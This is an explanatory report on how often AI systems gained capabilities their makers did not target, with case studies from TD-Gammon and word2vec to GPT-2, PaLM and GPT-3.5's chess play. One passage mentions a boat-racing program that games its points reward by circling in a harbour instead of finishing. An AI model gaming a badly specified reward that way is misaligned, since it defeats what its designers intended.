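# Unintended AI Capabilities: How Often They Appeared and What Follows for Forecasting and Safety

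## What makes a capability unintended

An unintended capability is something an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, reliably enough to matter, that its makers did not set out to produce. Many familiar examples come from large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Translating, programming and finding security flaws in software all appeared, at least in their first forms, in models that nobody had built for those jobs. Other well-known achievements were planned. The laboratory DeepMind set out to build a program that could play the board game Go and another that could predict the shapes of proteins, and it succeeded at both.

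If unintended capabilities are common, what developers are working on is a poor guide to what their next system will do, and a developer cannot keep a dangerous ability out of a model just by not aiming for it. But any count of unintended capabilities depends on what "intended" means and on evidence about developers' intentions, which companies mostly do not disclose.

### How a language model gets its abilities

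A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters, or weights). These numbers start out random, and programmers specify only how training should adjust them, rather than writing the model's abilities in by hand. What the finished model can do is therefore "discovered, not designed", a phrase from an explainer by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

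The first and longest stage is pretraining. Developers gather text from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and adjust the mix of topics and sources, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. The model then predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in the text, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right token a little more likely. Because text records people doing almost everything that can be done in writing, pretraining favours a great many skills that no one has listed. For example, being able to translate helps a model predict an English sentence that follows its French original, and being able to add helps it predict a page of worked sums.

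Pretraining produces a base model, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally not yet suited to practical applications. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because questions often appear in lists. Developers therefore fine-tune it. In supervised fine-tuning, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines, the model still learns to predict the next token, but from prompts paired with good responses. The last step is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a reward signal strengthens whatever led to the better ones. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) distinguishes two sources of reward: a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, and an automatic check, which works for subjects like mathematics where a rule can determine whether an answer is correct.

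Developers can aim for a capability at any stage of training. The *Olmo 3* (2025) report has separate sections on pretraining, "midtraining", an extension to longer texts, fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer who wants a model to be better at mathematics could add mathematical text early in training or reward correct answers at the end, and either would count as aiming for that capability.

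A prompt is the text a user gives a finished model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, *Chess Puzzles* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, has 100 computer-generated positions, each with a single best move, and an answer counts only if it matches that move exactly. For comparison with the models' scores, Epoch gave samples of 20 puzzles to five experienced players, and the best two got 75% right. A benchmark can only measure what someone thought to include. CSET adds that tests can generally show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one, since a better prompt may always bring out more.

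### Three questions

Three questions sort the cases, and each takes an answer of yes, partly or no.

| Question | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the makers target the capability? | They chose data, an objective or a reward in order to produce it | They made choices that favoured it, for a broader or unknown purpose | No such choice is on record |
| Did anyone foresee it in writing? | Before training, someone predicted this capability at roughly this level | Someone predicted a weaker or more general version | No prediction is on record |
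| Did the makers find it before release? | They had measured or described it before outsiders had access | They knew of part of it, or knew of it in a related model | Outside users found it first |

A by-product is a capability that its makers did not target, whether or not anybody expected it. An accident, in the strict sense, is a by-product that nobody foresaw. If the answer to either of the first two questions is "partly", the case is not a strict accident. The third question is independent of the first two, because a company can aim at a skill, get it, and fail to notice how good it is until customers do.

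In the table, a capability counts as targeted only if developers made a choice for the sake of that particular capability. A general wish for a model to be good at everything does not count. Havlík (2025) observes in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that neural networks were not an unintended result, since people made a targeted effort to build them, but building a network on purpose is different from choosing each of its skills. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) contrasts systems that engineers design or train to produce a target behaviour with a quartz crystal, which generates electricity under pressure although that property "was never a target of design, learning, or selection". A language model is engineered as a whole, but many of its particular capabilities are more like the crystal's. For example, adding an extra collection of code to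 make a model program better is targeting, whereas scraping the whole web is not, even though it brings in code along with recipes and football reports.

The rule's drawback is that it depends on purpose, which leaves less evidence than data does. The second question is easier to check because published predictions are dated, but an answer of "no" can only mean that nobody has found a prediction.

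### Abrupt abilities and badly written objectives

Much of the writing on this subject uses the word "emergent", which has two meanings. In a survey of the literature, Krakauer and colleagues found that some researchers mean a sharp jump in performance as models grow. In their example, three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of problems right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Other researchers mean any ability that a model was not explicitly trained for, such as analogical or legal reasoning, even without a sharp jump.

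Whether an ability was intended is a separate question from whether it appears abruptly as models get larger. A company could train a series of models specifically on arithmetic and still see no ability until the largest, while a skill nobody aimed at can improve a little with every model. Researchers dispute how much of the abruptness is real and how much comes from scoring methods that give no partial credit. Krakauer and colleagues would not use "emergent" to mean either unintended or abrupt, because in complexity science emergence requires a new and simpler description of how a system works inside. In this report, an emergent ability is one that smaller models lack and larger ones have, whether or not anyone intended it.

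Unintended capabilities can also be confused with unwanted ways of satisfying a badly written objective. Suppose a developer wants a program to win boat races but rewards it for points, and it learns to circle in a harbour because that earns more points than finishing. The result is surprising and unintended. The program is using its capability in an unwanted way, but that capability is steering a boat, which is what the training was for. AI Impacts, a research group, keeps a list of unexpected solutions by AI systems that deliberately mixes "goal misspecification" with "successful optimization". That is reasonable for a catalogue of surprises but would badly inflate a count of unintended capabilities. The categories can overlap. If the boat program also learned to exploit bugs in the game's software, that would be a new skill and a by-product of its training.

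### A hard case: chess

On 18 September 2023, OpenAI released a text model called GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. Late that evening, Slatton (2023) posted that it could play chess at around 1800 on the standard Elo rating scale. That is the level of a strong club player, while the average chess.com user is rated about 611, according to *LLM CHESS* (2025). Slatton had earlier reported that GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship at the time, could not play at all.

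In *Playing chess with large language models*, the computer scientist Carlini (2023) describes testing the new model within days and losing to it. Carlini wrote out the game so far in the notation used for published game records, under a header naming two famous players, and let the model predict what came next. The model made no illegal moves in a few thousand, even in positions that had never occurred online. Carlini described it as "designed to just write English text" and said readers should be very surprised.

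Acher, in *Debunking the Chessboard*, then used hundreds of automated games to estimate the model's Elo rating at about 1750. Illegal moves ended 16% of its games against the chess engine Stockfish, but most of these were the notation for a White win, usually given when the model was losing as Black, so they look a lot like resignations. An older OpenAI text model, text-davinci-003, produced illegal moves in 72 games out of 73.

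At that point the natural answer to all three questions was no. Then in December 2023 Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper on a different subject, how weak models might supervise strong ones. They used chess puzzles as one of their tests, and they mentioned in an appendix that GPT-4's pretraining data contained chess games in the standard notation and that "only games with players of Elo 1800 or higher were included in pretraining".

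That sentence changes the case, but less than people often assume. It concerns GPT-4. A footnote explains that the models in the study share GPT-4's pretraining dataset and that the series does not include GPT-3.5, so the paper gives no information about the model that caused the surprise. Burns and colleagues also don't give the number of games or the reason for the filter. The 1800 threshold is a minimum, and most of the players included were presumably stronger, so its match with the 1800 rating may mean little.

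The filter does show that somebody made a decision about chess, since ordinary cleaning removes duplicates and junk without regard to player ratings. That person may have wanted a model that played well, which would be targeting by any standard. They may also have just seen weak games as low-quality text, in which case the choice only happened to favour the skill. For GPT-4, the answer to the first question is therefore "partly", leaning towards yes.

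For GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct an outsider has to work from indirect evidence, and there is a fair amount of it:

- The post *OpenAI seems to train on >1% chess* describes sampling from davinci-002, another OpenAI model, with nothing in the prompt except the marker for the start of a document. About 4% of the resulting texts were chess games. Its author warns that chess records are short, so the share of all tokens is probably lower, and that the games might have come in during later fine-tuning.
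- Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, compared a small general model with a version of the same model that other researchers had trained further on chess text. On checkmate puzzles the original chose a correct move 1.2% of the time and the chess-trained version 27.9%.
- General progress did not bring the skill along automatically. Of the models that *LLM CHESS* rated in late 2025, only one, OpenAI's o3, beat the average chess.com user.

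The last item should count for less, because how well a model plays depends heavily on how the game is presented to it. Willison (2024) describes experiments by the blogger Dynomight, who got a chat model, GPT-4o, to play almost as well as the 2023 model by showing it three examples and having it repeat all the previous moves before choosing its own. Some models that seem unable to play may just need a different prompt. Even so, the evidence as a whole makes it likely that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct was trained on a great many game records.

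Carlini's experiments also indicate that the model almost certainly learned chess through plain text prediction. When White played a joke opening that moved the king out on the second move, the model replied with the same terrible move, as human players do when they are fooling around. It also solved only half as many puzzles when Carlini replaced the real moves leading up to a position with an absurd sequence ending in the same place. A system that had learned from rewards for winning would have little reason to do either. If the objective was text prediction, developers could have targeted chess only through their choice of training data. An outsider can tell from sampling that a model has seen a lot of chess, but not whether someone added the games deliberately or they arrived in a bulk download.

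The answer to the other two questions is also "partly." Researchers had already trained GPT-2, a much earlier model, on millions of chess games, and Acher recalls that it made legal moves and played standard openings well but then blundered. So people knew that a language model could learn some chess, though no one seems to have predicted that an all-purpose text model would play at club level. On whether the ability was discovered before release, Acher quotes a post by Boris Power of OpenAI: "I don't think anything has been published, unfortunately. ELO is around 1800". Post IDs on X (formerly Twitter) encode the time of posting, and this one dates from 11 August 2023, more than five weeks before the release. The quoted words don't name the model, but Power was already giving a chess rating while outsiders were sharing videos of ChatGPT's illegal moves.

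The chess skill is therefore not an accident in the strict sense, as one sentence in the appendix of an unrelated paper showed. If Burns and colleagues had picked a different puzzle, the skill would probably still be a standard example of an accidental capability. When developers don't disclose their training data, people tend to mistake targeted skills for by-products. People also make the opposite mistake when they find a lot of relevant training text and assume that somebody included it on purpose.

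## Games, speech and vision before 2017

Before language models, it was usually clear what an AI system was meant to do. Until about 2017, an impressive capability was usually the goal of a specific project, with a budget and an agreed test. For example, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran on 480 custom chips designed only for chess.

### One project, one skill

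| Project | What the makers optimised | How they measured success |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (chess) | Search speed, and a formula for scoring positions | A match against the world champion |
| Speech recognition | Agreement with human transcripts of recordings | Word error rate: wrong, missing and added words, relative to the number of words spoken |
| ImageNet contest (vision) | Choosing the right one of 1,000 labels for a photograph | Share of new photographs labelled correctly |
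| Neural machine translation | The probability of a human translation, given the original | BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations |
| AlphaGo (Go) | Predicting strong players' moves, then winning games against itself | Matches against top professionals |
| AlphaFold (proteins) | Agreement with protein shapes measured in laboratories | A contest on proteins whose shapes were not yet public |

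Deep Blue grew out of a chess side project by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, one of them, Murray Campbell, told Scientific American. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) recalls wanting to see what would happen if an existing type of chess machine ran a thousand times faster. Hoane and Hsu (2001) credit the victory to the machine's search chips, parallel processors, complex scoring formula and database of grandmaster games. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them on features its designers took largely from chess books.

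The other projects in the table used systems that learned from examples, but developers still chose the examples for the task. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) pointed out in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* that performance in speech recognition depended mainly on the amount of high-quality transcribed speech available, often only millions of words. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, a neural network left the right label out of its top five guesses for about 15% of photographs, against about 26% for the runner-up. Most of the field then switched to neural networks. Translation researchers counted progress in single BLEU points. Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, reported a record 25.9 BLEU on one English–German test, an improvement of 1.0.

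These systems could still surprise people by how well they did their intended tasks. When Google moved its translation service to neural networks in late 2016, Google Translate became the top trend on Japanese Twitter, according to The New York Times' *The Great A.I. Awakening* (2016), but Google had trained the system to translate. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, sooner than many experts expected, and winning at Go was likewise the project's goal. DeepMind then set out to predict protein structures, and by 2020 AlphaFold's predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements for most of the proteins in a prediction contest. AlphaFold's skill with complexes of several proteins is a less clear example of an intended capability.

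Narrow systems had few ways to do anything unplanned. An ImageNet network could only output one of 1,000 labels, whatever else it had learned, and Deep Blue could only output a chess move. A language model outputs text, which can contain a translation, a computer program or a chess move. Researchers also had little reason to test a narrow system on anything outside its intended task, so they may have missed some unintended capabilities.

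The exceptions come from two things designers did not specify. They set the goal of a game-playing program but not always its strategy, and once neural networks replaced hand-written rules, they no longer decided how a system would represent its subject internally.

### The backgammon openings

Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes a program that taught itself backgammon. Tesauro built it to test a method of reinforcement learning. The program was a neural network that looked at a position and estimated how the game would end. It played both sides, always choosing the move whose resulting position it rated best for the player making it. After each move, the training algorithm changed the network's weights, w, to bring its estimate for the last position, Y(t), closer to its estimate for the next one:

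w(t+1) − w(t) = α × [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), summed over positions k = 1 to t

Here α sets the size of the step, and the gradient ∇Y(k) shows how changing each weight would change the estimate for position k. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the correction also applies to earlier positions, with less for older ones. At the end of a game the actual result replaced the next estimate, so over many games information about winning and losing spread backwards from the final positions towards the opening.

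At first the networks moved at random, and their games could last thousands of moves, while games between people last 50 or 60. After 200,000 games, one network that received only the raw board position reached a strong intermediate level. It matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games. Tesauro then gave the new program Neurogammon's hand-made features as extra inputs, and it played better than every earlier backgammon program. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

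TD-Gammon played some opening rolls differently from experts. After a 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1, experts had for 30 years almost always "slotted", moving one checker from their 6 point to their 5 point. This exposes the checker but gives a strong position if the opponent misses it. TD-Gammon preferred to split the two checkers farthest back, by moving one of them from the 24 point to the 23. In 1992 Robertie published an analysis comparing the two plays by rollout, in which the program played each position to the end thousands of times with different dice. A few top players tried splitting and did well in tournaments. By 1995, Tesauro writes, slotting with these rolls had virtually disappeared from tournament play. This account comes from the program's inventor, and the rollouts relied on the program's own play to evaluate the move it preferred, but tournament players would presumably have gone back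 to slotting if splitting had made them lose more often.

The new openings are still not a by-product in this report's sense, because Tesauro rewarded the program for winning, and better openings win more games. The training targeted skill at backgammon, and only the particular moves were a surprise. The same is true of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee, which commentators at first suspected was a mistake. Nobody seems to have foreseen how strong TD-Gammon would be, which Tesauro puts well beyond what earlier research gave reason to expect. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver describe "lingering disappointment" that several attempts to get similar results in Othello, Go or chess had failed. Tesauro's explanation was that dice expose a backgammon program to varied positions, whereas a program playing itself at a game without chance can get stuck in a narrow set of them.

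### King minus man plus woman

In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues introduced word2vec, a method that represents each word as a vector, here a list of a few hundred numbers. In one version, a simple network uses each word in a text to predict the words up to ten places before and after it. Training adjusts the vectors to improve those predictions, so words that appear near similar words end up with similar vectors. The training data contains no analogy exercises.

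The vectors can often complete analogies anyway. To find the word that is to "woman" as "king" is to "man", take the vector for king, subtract the one for man, add the one for woman, and look for the word whose vector points in the most similar direction. Suppose that vectors had just two numbers, the first for royalty and the second positive for male and negative for female. (Real vectors have no such neat labels.) Let king be (8, 3), man (1, 1), woman (1, −1) and queen (8, −2). Then:

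king − man + woman = (8 − 1 + 1, 3 − 1 − 1) = (8, 1)

The result, (8, 1), keeps the royalty of king and moves towards queen, but is still closer to king. The standard procedure returns "queen" here only because it excludes the three words in the question before finding the nearest one, a step that Mikolov and colleagues mention in a parenthesis.

The step makes a large difference with real vectors too. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, ran the test without it, and in 93% of cases the answer was just the starting word, "king" in this example. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, found that accuracy on the original test questions fell from 74% to 21%. They also showed that the step had distorted a well-known demonstration of sexism in word vectors. Asked to complete "he is to doctor as she is to", the usual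 code returned "nurse", but it was barred from returning "doctor", which was the answer once they lifted the restriction. (Nissim and colleagues agree that word vectors do contain human biases, and object only to this way of measuring them.)

A right answer is weaker evidence that the vectors store "female version of" as a consistent direction if the code rules out the words in the question, although Linzen acknowledges that anyone solving an analogy by hand would rule them out too. For plurals, Linzen got the right answer 70% of the time by ignoring the first pair of words and picking the nearest neighbour of the third word.

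Some of the effect survives the criticism. Averaged over all the categories of question, the full calculation scored about 60% on one of Linzen's sets of vectors, while the nearest-neighbour shortcut scored about 24%. The arithmetic also works after researchers remove all the word pairs that make up a given analogy from the training text, so the network isn't just repeating passages that mention kings and queens together. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) set out to explain this result in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*. Roughly, if the words that appear near "king" and "queen" differ in the same way as the words that appear near "man" and "woman", the difference between the vectors will be similar for both pairs.

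The ability to solve analogies by adding and subtracting word vectors was unplanned when it first appeared, but word2vec, which people often cite as an example of an unplanned ability, was designed to improve it. Mikolov and other colleagues had already found the ability in an earlier network trained to predict text, and called it somewhat surprising. For word2vec, Mikolov's team set out to "maximize accuracy of these vector operations", and compared network designs on a test they wrote with 19,544 questions. The older type of network scored 24.6%, and their best new one, trained on far more text, scored 65.6%. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (Chen, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) traces the idea to earlier cognitive scientists who proposed treating analogies as parallelograms. That is the same geometry, though proposing it is different from predicting that a network would learn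 it from raw text.

### Object detectors in a scene network

In a cleaner case from vision, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, trained a network on 2.4 million photographs, each labelled as one of 205 kinds of place, such as a bedroom or an art gallery. None of the labels named an object in the picture. The network chose the right kind of place 50% of the time.

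To find out what the network relied on, the researchers removed pieces of a photograph one at a time for as long as the network still recognised the place. The bed remained in 87% of the bedroom photographs. They then took individual units (artificial neurons) and showed workers the 60 images that activated each one most strongly, with the relevant regions marked. Many of the 256 units in a late layer had an obvious subject, including 15 that responded to buildings, nine to people and six to different kinds of lamp. In the same layer, 115 units did not detect objects.

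The detectors seem to have formed because objects are useful for telling places apart. The number of units detecting an object correlated at 0.84 with how often that object was the most informative one for identifying a scene, but only at 0.54 with how common it was in photographs.

The network still output only the name of a place, but by reading its inner units, Zhou and colleagues could also use it to mark where objects were, a capability nobody had asked for. "Detector" may be too strong a word. The 60 strongest responses show which images activate a unit most strongly, and a unit could pass as a lamp detector on that test while missing most lamps. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) examines this doubt. Zhou and colleagues also checked the units against photographs with every object outlined, and many did well. The skill is a by-product, but not entirely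 unforeseen, because earlier researchers had found units sensitive to objects in a network trained without labels.

### A translation model that outgrew translation

Methods can also be useful beyond their original purpose. Researchers soon found that networks trained for the ImageNet contest were good starting points for other vision tasks. The most important example is the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) and that today's language models are built on.

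*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) presented the transformer as a better way to translate. Older networks read a sentence one word at a time, so information had to pass through many steps to connect distant words. A transformer compares all the words with one another at once, scores each pair, and uses the scores to blend information from the relevant words. In *Transformer*, Uszkoreit (2017), one of the inventors, gives the example of "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river", where the network can connect "bank" directly to "river" and so work out which kind of bank is meant. The larger version trained for three and a half days on eight graphics chips and scored 28.4 BLEU on an English–German test, more than two points above the previous best.

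The Transformer's inventors expected it to be useful beyond translation. In the same paper, they tested it on parsing, or working out a sentence's grammatical structure, and it beat all but one of the earlier systems with almost no adjustment. They wrote that they planned to extend it to images, audio and video, and Uszkoreit reported that they had started on images and video by August 2017. In slides also titled *Attention is all you need*, another inventor, Łukasz Kaiser, described a related model trained on eight tasks at once, including image recognition and four translation tasks. In one slide, he asked why training on ImageNet pictures had improved the model's results on a collection of parsed English sentences.

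The transformer's inventors foresaw that the design would work on many kinds of data. They do not seem to have predicted that one transformer trained on general text could be used for tasks nobody had in mind during training. In The Batch's *AI Transformed*, an interview from after the release of GPT-3, co-inventor Noam Shazeer said he was "very pleasantly surprised" that a model trained once, at great expense, could cheaply solve "all sorts of problems". Because the transformer is a method, it doesn't belong in a count of unintended capabilities, but most of the cases in such a count came from models built on it.

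## Translation and other language skills, 2016 to 2019

Language skills that nobody had specifically trained for appeared slightly before the transformer, in an older type of network. *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (Johnson, Schuster et al., 2016) reported that one model could translate from Portuguese to Spanish although its training data contained no Portuguese–Spanish translations. By 2019, OpenAI had a model that could translate a little French without any translation training.

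### Language pairs missing from the training data

Translation systems at the time usually handled one pair of languages in one direction. Google supported more than 100 languages, so covering every combination that way would have taken about 10,000 models. Johnson and colleagues wanted a single model that could translate between many languages. They kept the network's design and changed only the data, adding an artificial token for the target language at the start of each input sentence. The model had to infer the source language from the sentence itself.

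The token lets a user request a translation between two languages that were never paired in training. Suppose a model was trained to translate Portuguese into English and English into Spanish. Every Portuguese sentence in its training data began with the token for English. A user can substitute the token for Spanish, and the model may produce Spanish if it represents Portuguese and English sentences in similar ways. Researchers call this zero-shot translation because the model has had zero examples of that language pair.

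The usual alternative is bridging, which means translating into English first and then from English into the target language. Johnson and colleagues compared the methods on Portuguese to Spanish, using BLEU, the score for overlap with human translations:

| Method | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot, after training on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish | 21.62 |
| Zero-shot, after training on both pairs in both directions | 24.75 |
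| Bridging through English | 30.91 |
| A model trained directly on Portuguese–Spanish translations | 31.50 |
| The better zero-shot model, after a little extra training on Portuguese–Spanish translations | 31.77 |

Zero-shot translation worked, but translating through English was clearly better, especially between unrelated languages. From Spanish to Japanese, another of Google's models scored 9.14 zero-shot and 18.00 through English.

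The researchers also plotted the network's internal vectors while it translated the same sentences among English, Japanese and Korean. The vectors grouped by meaning rather than by language, which suggests that the network represented all three languages similarly. In a model trained on Portuguese and Spanish, though, the vectors for many zero-shot translations fell in a separate region, and those translations tended to score worse.

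Johnson and colleagues call zero-shot translation a surprising benefit and mention an "initial expectation that this would not work at all". But Google had trained the model to translate, and only the pairing of languages was new. An earlier team had already aimed for zero-shot translation, but succeeded only after further training its model on translations the model had generated. The capability was therefore partly intended and partly foreseen.

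### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) at OpenAI trained a network of 4,096 units only to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then fitted a simple classifier that used the units' values to decide whether a piece of text was favourable. The classifier relied on surprisingly few units, and the researchers found a single one that tracked sentiment as the network processed text. Its value shifted sharply at words like "best" and "horrendous".

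The researchers classified 92.30% of a set of film reviews correctly by setting a cut-off on that one unit. Using all 4,096 units reached only 92.88%, while the best system of the time reached 94.09%. On single sentences from film reviews, the full set of units scored 91.8%, a record. The network also wrote favourable reviews when the researchers fixed the unit at a positive value, and mostly complaints when they fixed it at a negative one.

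Tracking sentiment probably helps a model predict the text of a review, because a review that opens with a complaint is likely to continue with more complaints. Even so, the OpenAI team wrote in a post about the work, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), that they were "very surprised" that the model had learned an interpretable feature.

Radford and colleagues picked Amazon reviews "since we are interested in high-quality sentiment representations", so the skill counts as targeted. They were surprised, though, that the network stored almost everything about sentiment in one of its 4,096 units.

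The model did poorly on text unlike reviews, such as descriptions of images. To fix this, Radford and colleagues suggested training on a wider mix of text that better covered the tasks they cared about.

### GPT-2

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) tried a broader mix of training text in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, which introduced GPT-2, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters. They collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three "karma", the site's measure of approval. The resulting dataset, WebText, contained about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text.

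OpenAI deliberately removed non-English pages from GPT-2's training data. A language detector found only about 10 megabytes of French in what remained, or 0.025% of the total. Researchers had typically used about 500 times as much French to build translation systems without paired texts.

Radford and colleagues tested translation by giving GPT-2 a few English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French translation, and then a new English sentence and an equals sign. GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU, slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. It scored higher from French to English, at 11.5, which they attribute to its strong command of English. The best system built without paired texts scored 33.5.

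To get summaries from GPT-2, researchers put "TL;DR:" after a news article. People online write this abbreviation (for "too long; didn't read") before a short version of a long text. GPT-2's output looked like a summary but often got details wrong, such as how many cars were in a crash. On a measure of overlap with human summaries, it averaged 21.4, barely above the 21.0 for three sentences picked at random from the article. Without "TL;DR:" the score fell to 15.0, so the prompt did change what the model was doing.

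GPT-2 was better at answering questions about a passage, matching or beating three of four systems trained on more than 127,000 examples. It answered 4.1% of general knowledge questions correctly. Radford and colleagues judged that, without further training, it was still far from usable in practice.

### How predicting the next word can teach a task

The probability that a language model gives to a whole text x, with tokens s₁ to sₙ, is the product of its probabilities for each token given the ones before it:

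p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Training lowers the penalty −ln p(x), which is the sum of the penalties for the individual tokens. The lower the probability the model gave a token, the more that token adds to the sum.

Some of the text consists of people doing tasks. For example, WebText contained the phrase "Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement", followed by "translated to English" and then "Patented without government warranty". When the model reaches the English version, it has to predict those four words. The probabilities below are invented, and treat each word as one token:

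| Next word | Model that knows no French | Model that knows some French |
|---|---|---|
| Patented | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| without | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| government | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| warranty | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| Total penalty | 20.7 | 3.9 |

A model that has not learned any French can predict that an English phrase comes next, but not which one. Connecting *sans* with "without" and *gouvernement* with "government" makes the right words much more likely, so training strengthens those connections. Training also makes the model more likely to use those connections when the text includes the words "translated to English".

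The model could instead lower the penalty by memorising this one phrase, but that would not help with other French phrases. Connections that work on many pages lower the total penalty more. Radford and colleagues found that GPT-2 predicted pages outside its training data about as well as those in it, so it cannot have relied mainly on memorising.

Once the model is trained, a user can write a prompt that resembles the first half of a passage containing a sentence and its translation. The most likely continuation is a translation, so the model produces one. Adding "TL;DR:" after a text produces a summary for the same reason.

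Radford and colleagues also make the argument more generally. A dedicated translation system is trained to predict only the translated words. Those words are part of the text, so a model that predicted all text as well as possible would also predict them as well as possible. This is only true of an ideal model, and in early experiments they found that learning a task this way was much slower than training on it directly.

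In *Just Go Parallel*, Qorib, Li and Ng (2025) tested whether a model translates better when its training text places sentences next to their translations. They trained two 1.1-billion-parameter models on the same text, which included millions of sentences and their translations. For one model, they kept each sentence next to its translation. For the other, they shuffled the English sentences, so the translations were all still present but no longer beside the sentences they matched. The first model scored 21.95 BLEU from English to Indonesian and 27.48 from Indonesian to English, compared with 1.98 and 14.69 for the second.

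Qorib and colleagues also trained models on one translation direction at a time. A model that scored 44.19 when translating from English to Indonesian scored 0.07 in reverse. The researchers ran each experiment only once, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance. The models learned to translate more or less only in the direction shown in their training text.

Radford and colleagues thought from the start that GPT-2 might learn tasks from its training text. They wanted WebText to be as large and diverse as possible "in order to collect natural language demonstrations of tasks", and they drew inspiration from an earlier model that had learned to translate names between languages while training to write Wikipedia articles. But they did not want to assume in advance which tasks GPT-2 would perform, and the only decision they made about French was to remove it from WebText.

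Translation in GPT-2 is therefore a by-product, since the researchers hoped for many skills but did not target this one. It is not strictly an accident, because they expected a model of this kind to learn tasks from its text, even if they did not expect translating French to be one of them.

### Thirty million translations in PaLM

Radford and colleagues printed a few of the translations they found in WebText but did not count them. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) counted the translations in the training data of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Google trained PaLM on text in many languages but did not add translations on purpose.

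Briakou and colleagues searched the 780 billion tokens of training data for passages that mixed English with one of 44 other languages, then looked within each passage for pairs of sentences with the same meaning. Only 0.34% of passages contained a translated pair, but that came to more than 30 million pairs, including some in each of the 44 languages. The true number is higher because they did not look for translations between two non-English languages. An ordinary translation system trained on 3.3 million of the French–English pairs scored 37.3 BLEU, nearly matching the 38.1 of one trained on the same number of pairs from a standard translation dataset.

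Many of the translations came with labels, such as "French:" or "Français:", that look just like prompts. When the researchers wrote the target language's name in that language, PaLM's translations out of English improved by an average of 14 points on a 100-point scale, mainly because PaLM stopped answering in the wrong language.

To find out how much the translations mattered, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller versions of PaLM and removed one kind of text after another, adding other text each time to keep the total the same. These are the average BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, with no examples in the prompt:

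| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| No translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| No passages that mix languages | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

The smaller model lost more than half its score without the translations, which were in only 0.5% of its training examples. The larger one lost much less. It could even translate somewhat after training on English alone, although the filters must have missed some foreign text, as GPT-2's did. Larger models seem to need fewer explicit demonstrations, perhaps because they can learn more from stray phrases and from words that look alike in two languages. Nobody repeated the experiment on the full PaLM, so how much it depended on the translations is unknown.

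Other language skills depend much less on translations in the training data. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) removed all documents that mixed languages, about 2% of the text, and trained models with 1.35 billion parameters on the rest. Average translation scores fell from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU. Restoring only the documents that contained translations, such as Airbnb listings and thesis abstracts in two languages, brought the score back to 20.2. But the models could answer questions in one language about a passage in another nearly as well without any mixed-language documents. Apparently a model can learn that sentences in two languages have similar meanings by reading each language separately, but it needs examples of translations to translate precisely.

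Some developers now include those examples deliberately, making translation an intended skill rather than the by-product it was in GPT-2. *OpenSeal* (2026) further trained an existing model on translated sentences to improve its performance in Southeast Asian languages. Replacing the translations with unrelated text in the same languages lowered scores for translating from English from 31.12 to 22.03. *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) joined whole documents to their translations during pretraining.

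### The Bengali claim

On 16 April 2023, the CBS programme 60 Minutes broadcast an interview with Google executives. The correspondent, Scott Pelley, said that a Google program had "adapted on its own" after someone prompted it in Bengali, which Pelley said it was not trained to know. James Manyika, a Google vice president, said that with very little prompting "it can now translate all of Bengali". CBS later told The Daily Beast that the program was PaLM.

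Google had in fact trained PaLM on Bengali. BuzzFeed News reported that the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell had pointed to Google's paper on the model, which listed Bengali as 0.026% of the training data. If that is a share of tokens, it comes to about 200 million tokens. In a study published the month after the broadcast, Briakou and colleagues counted 826,933 passages in Bengali alone.

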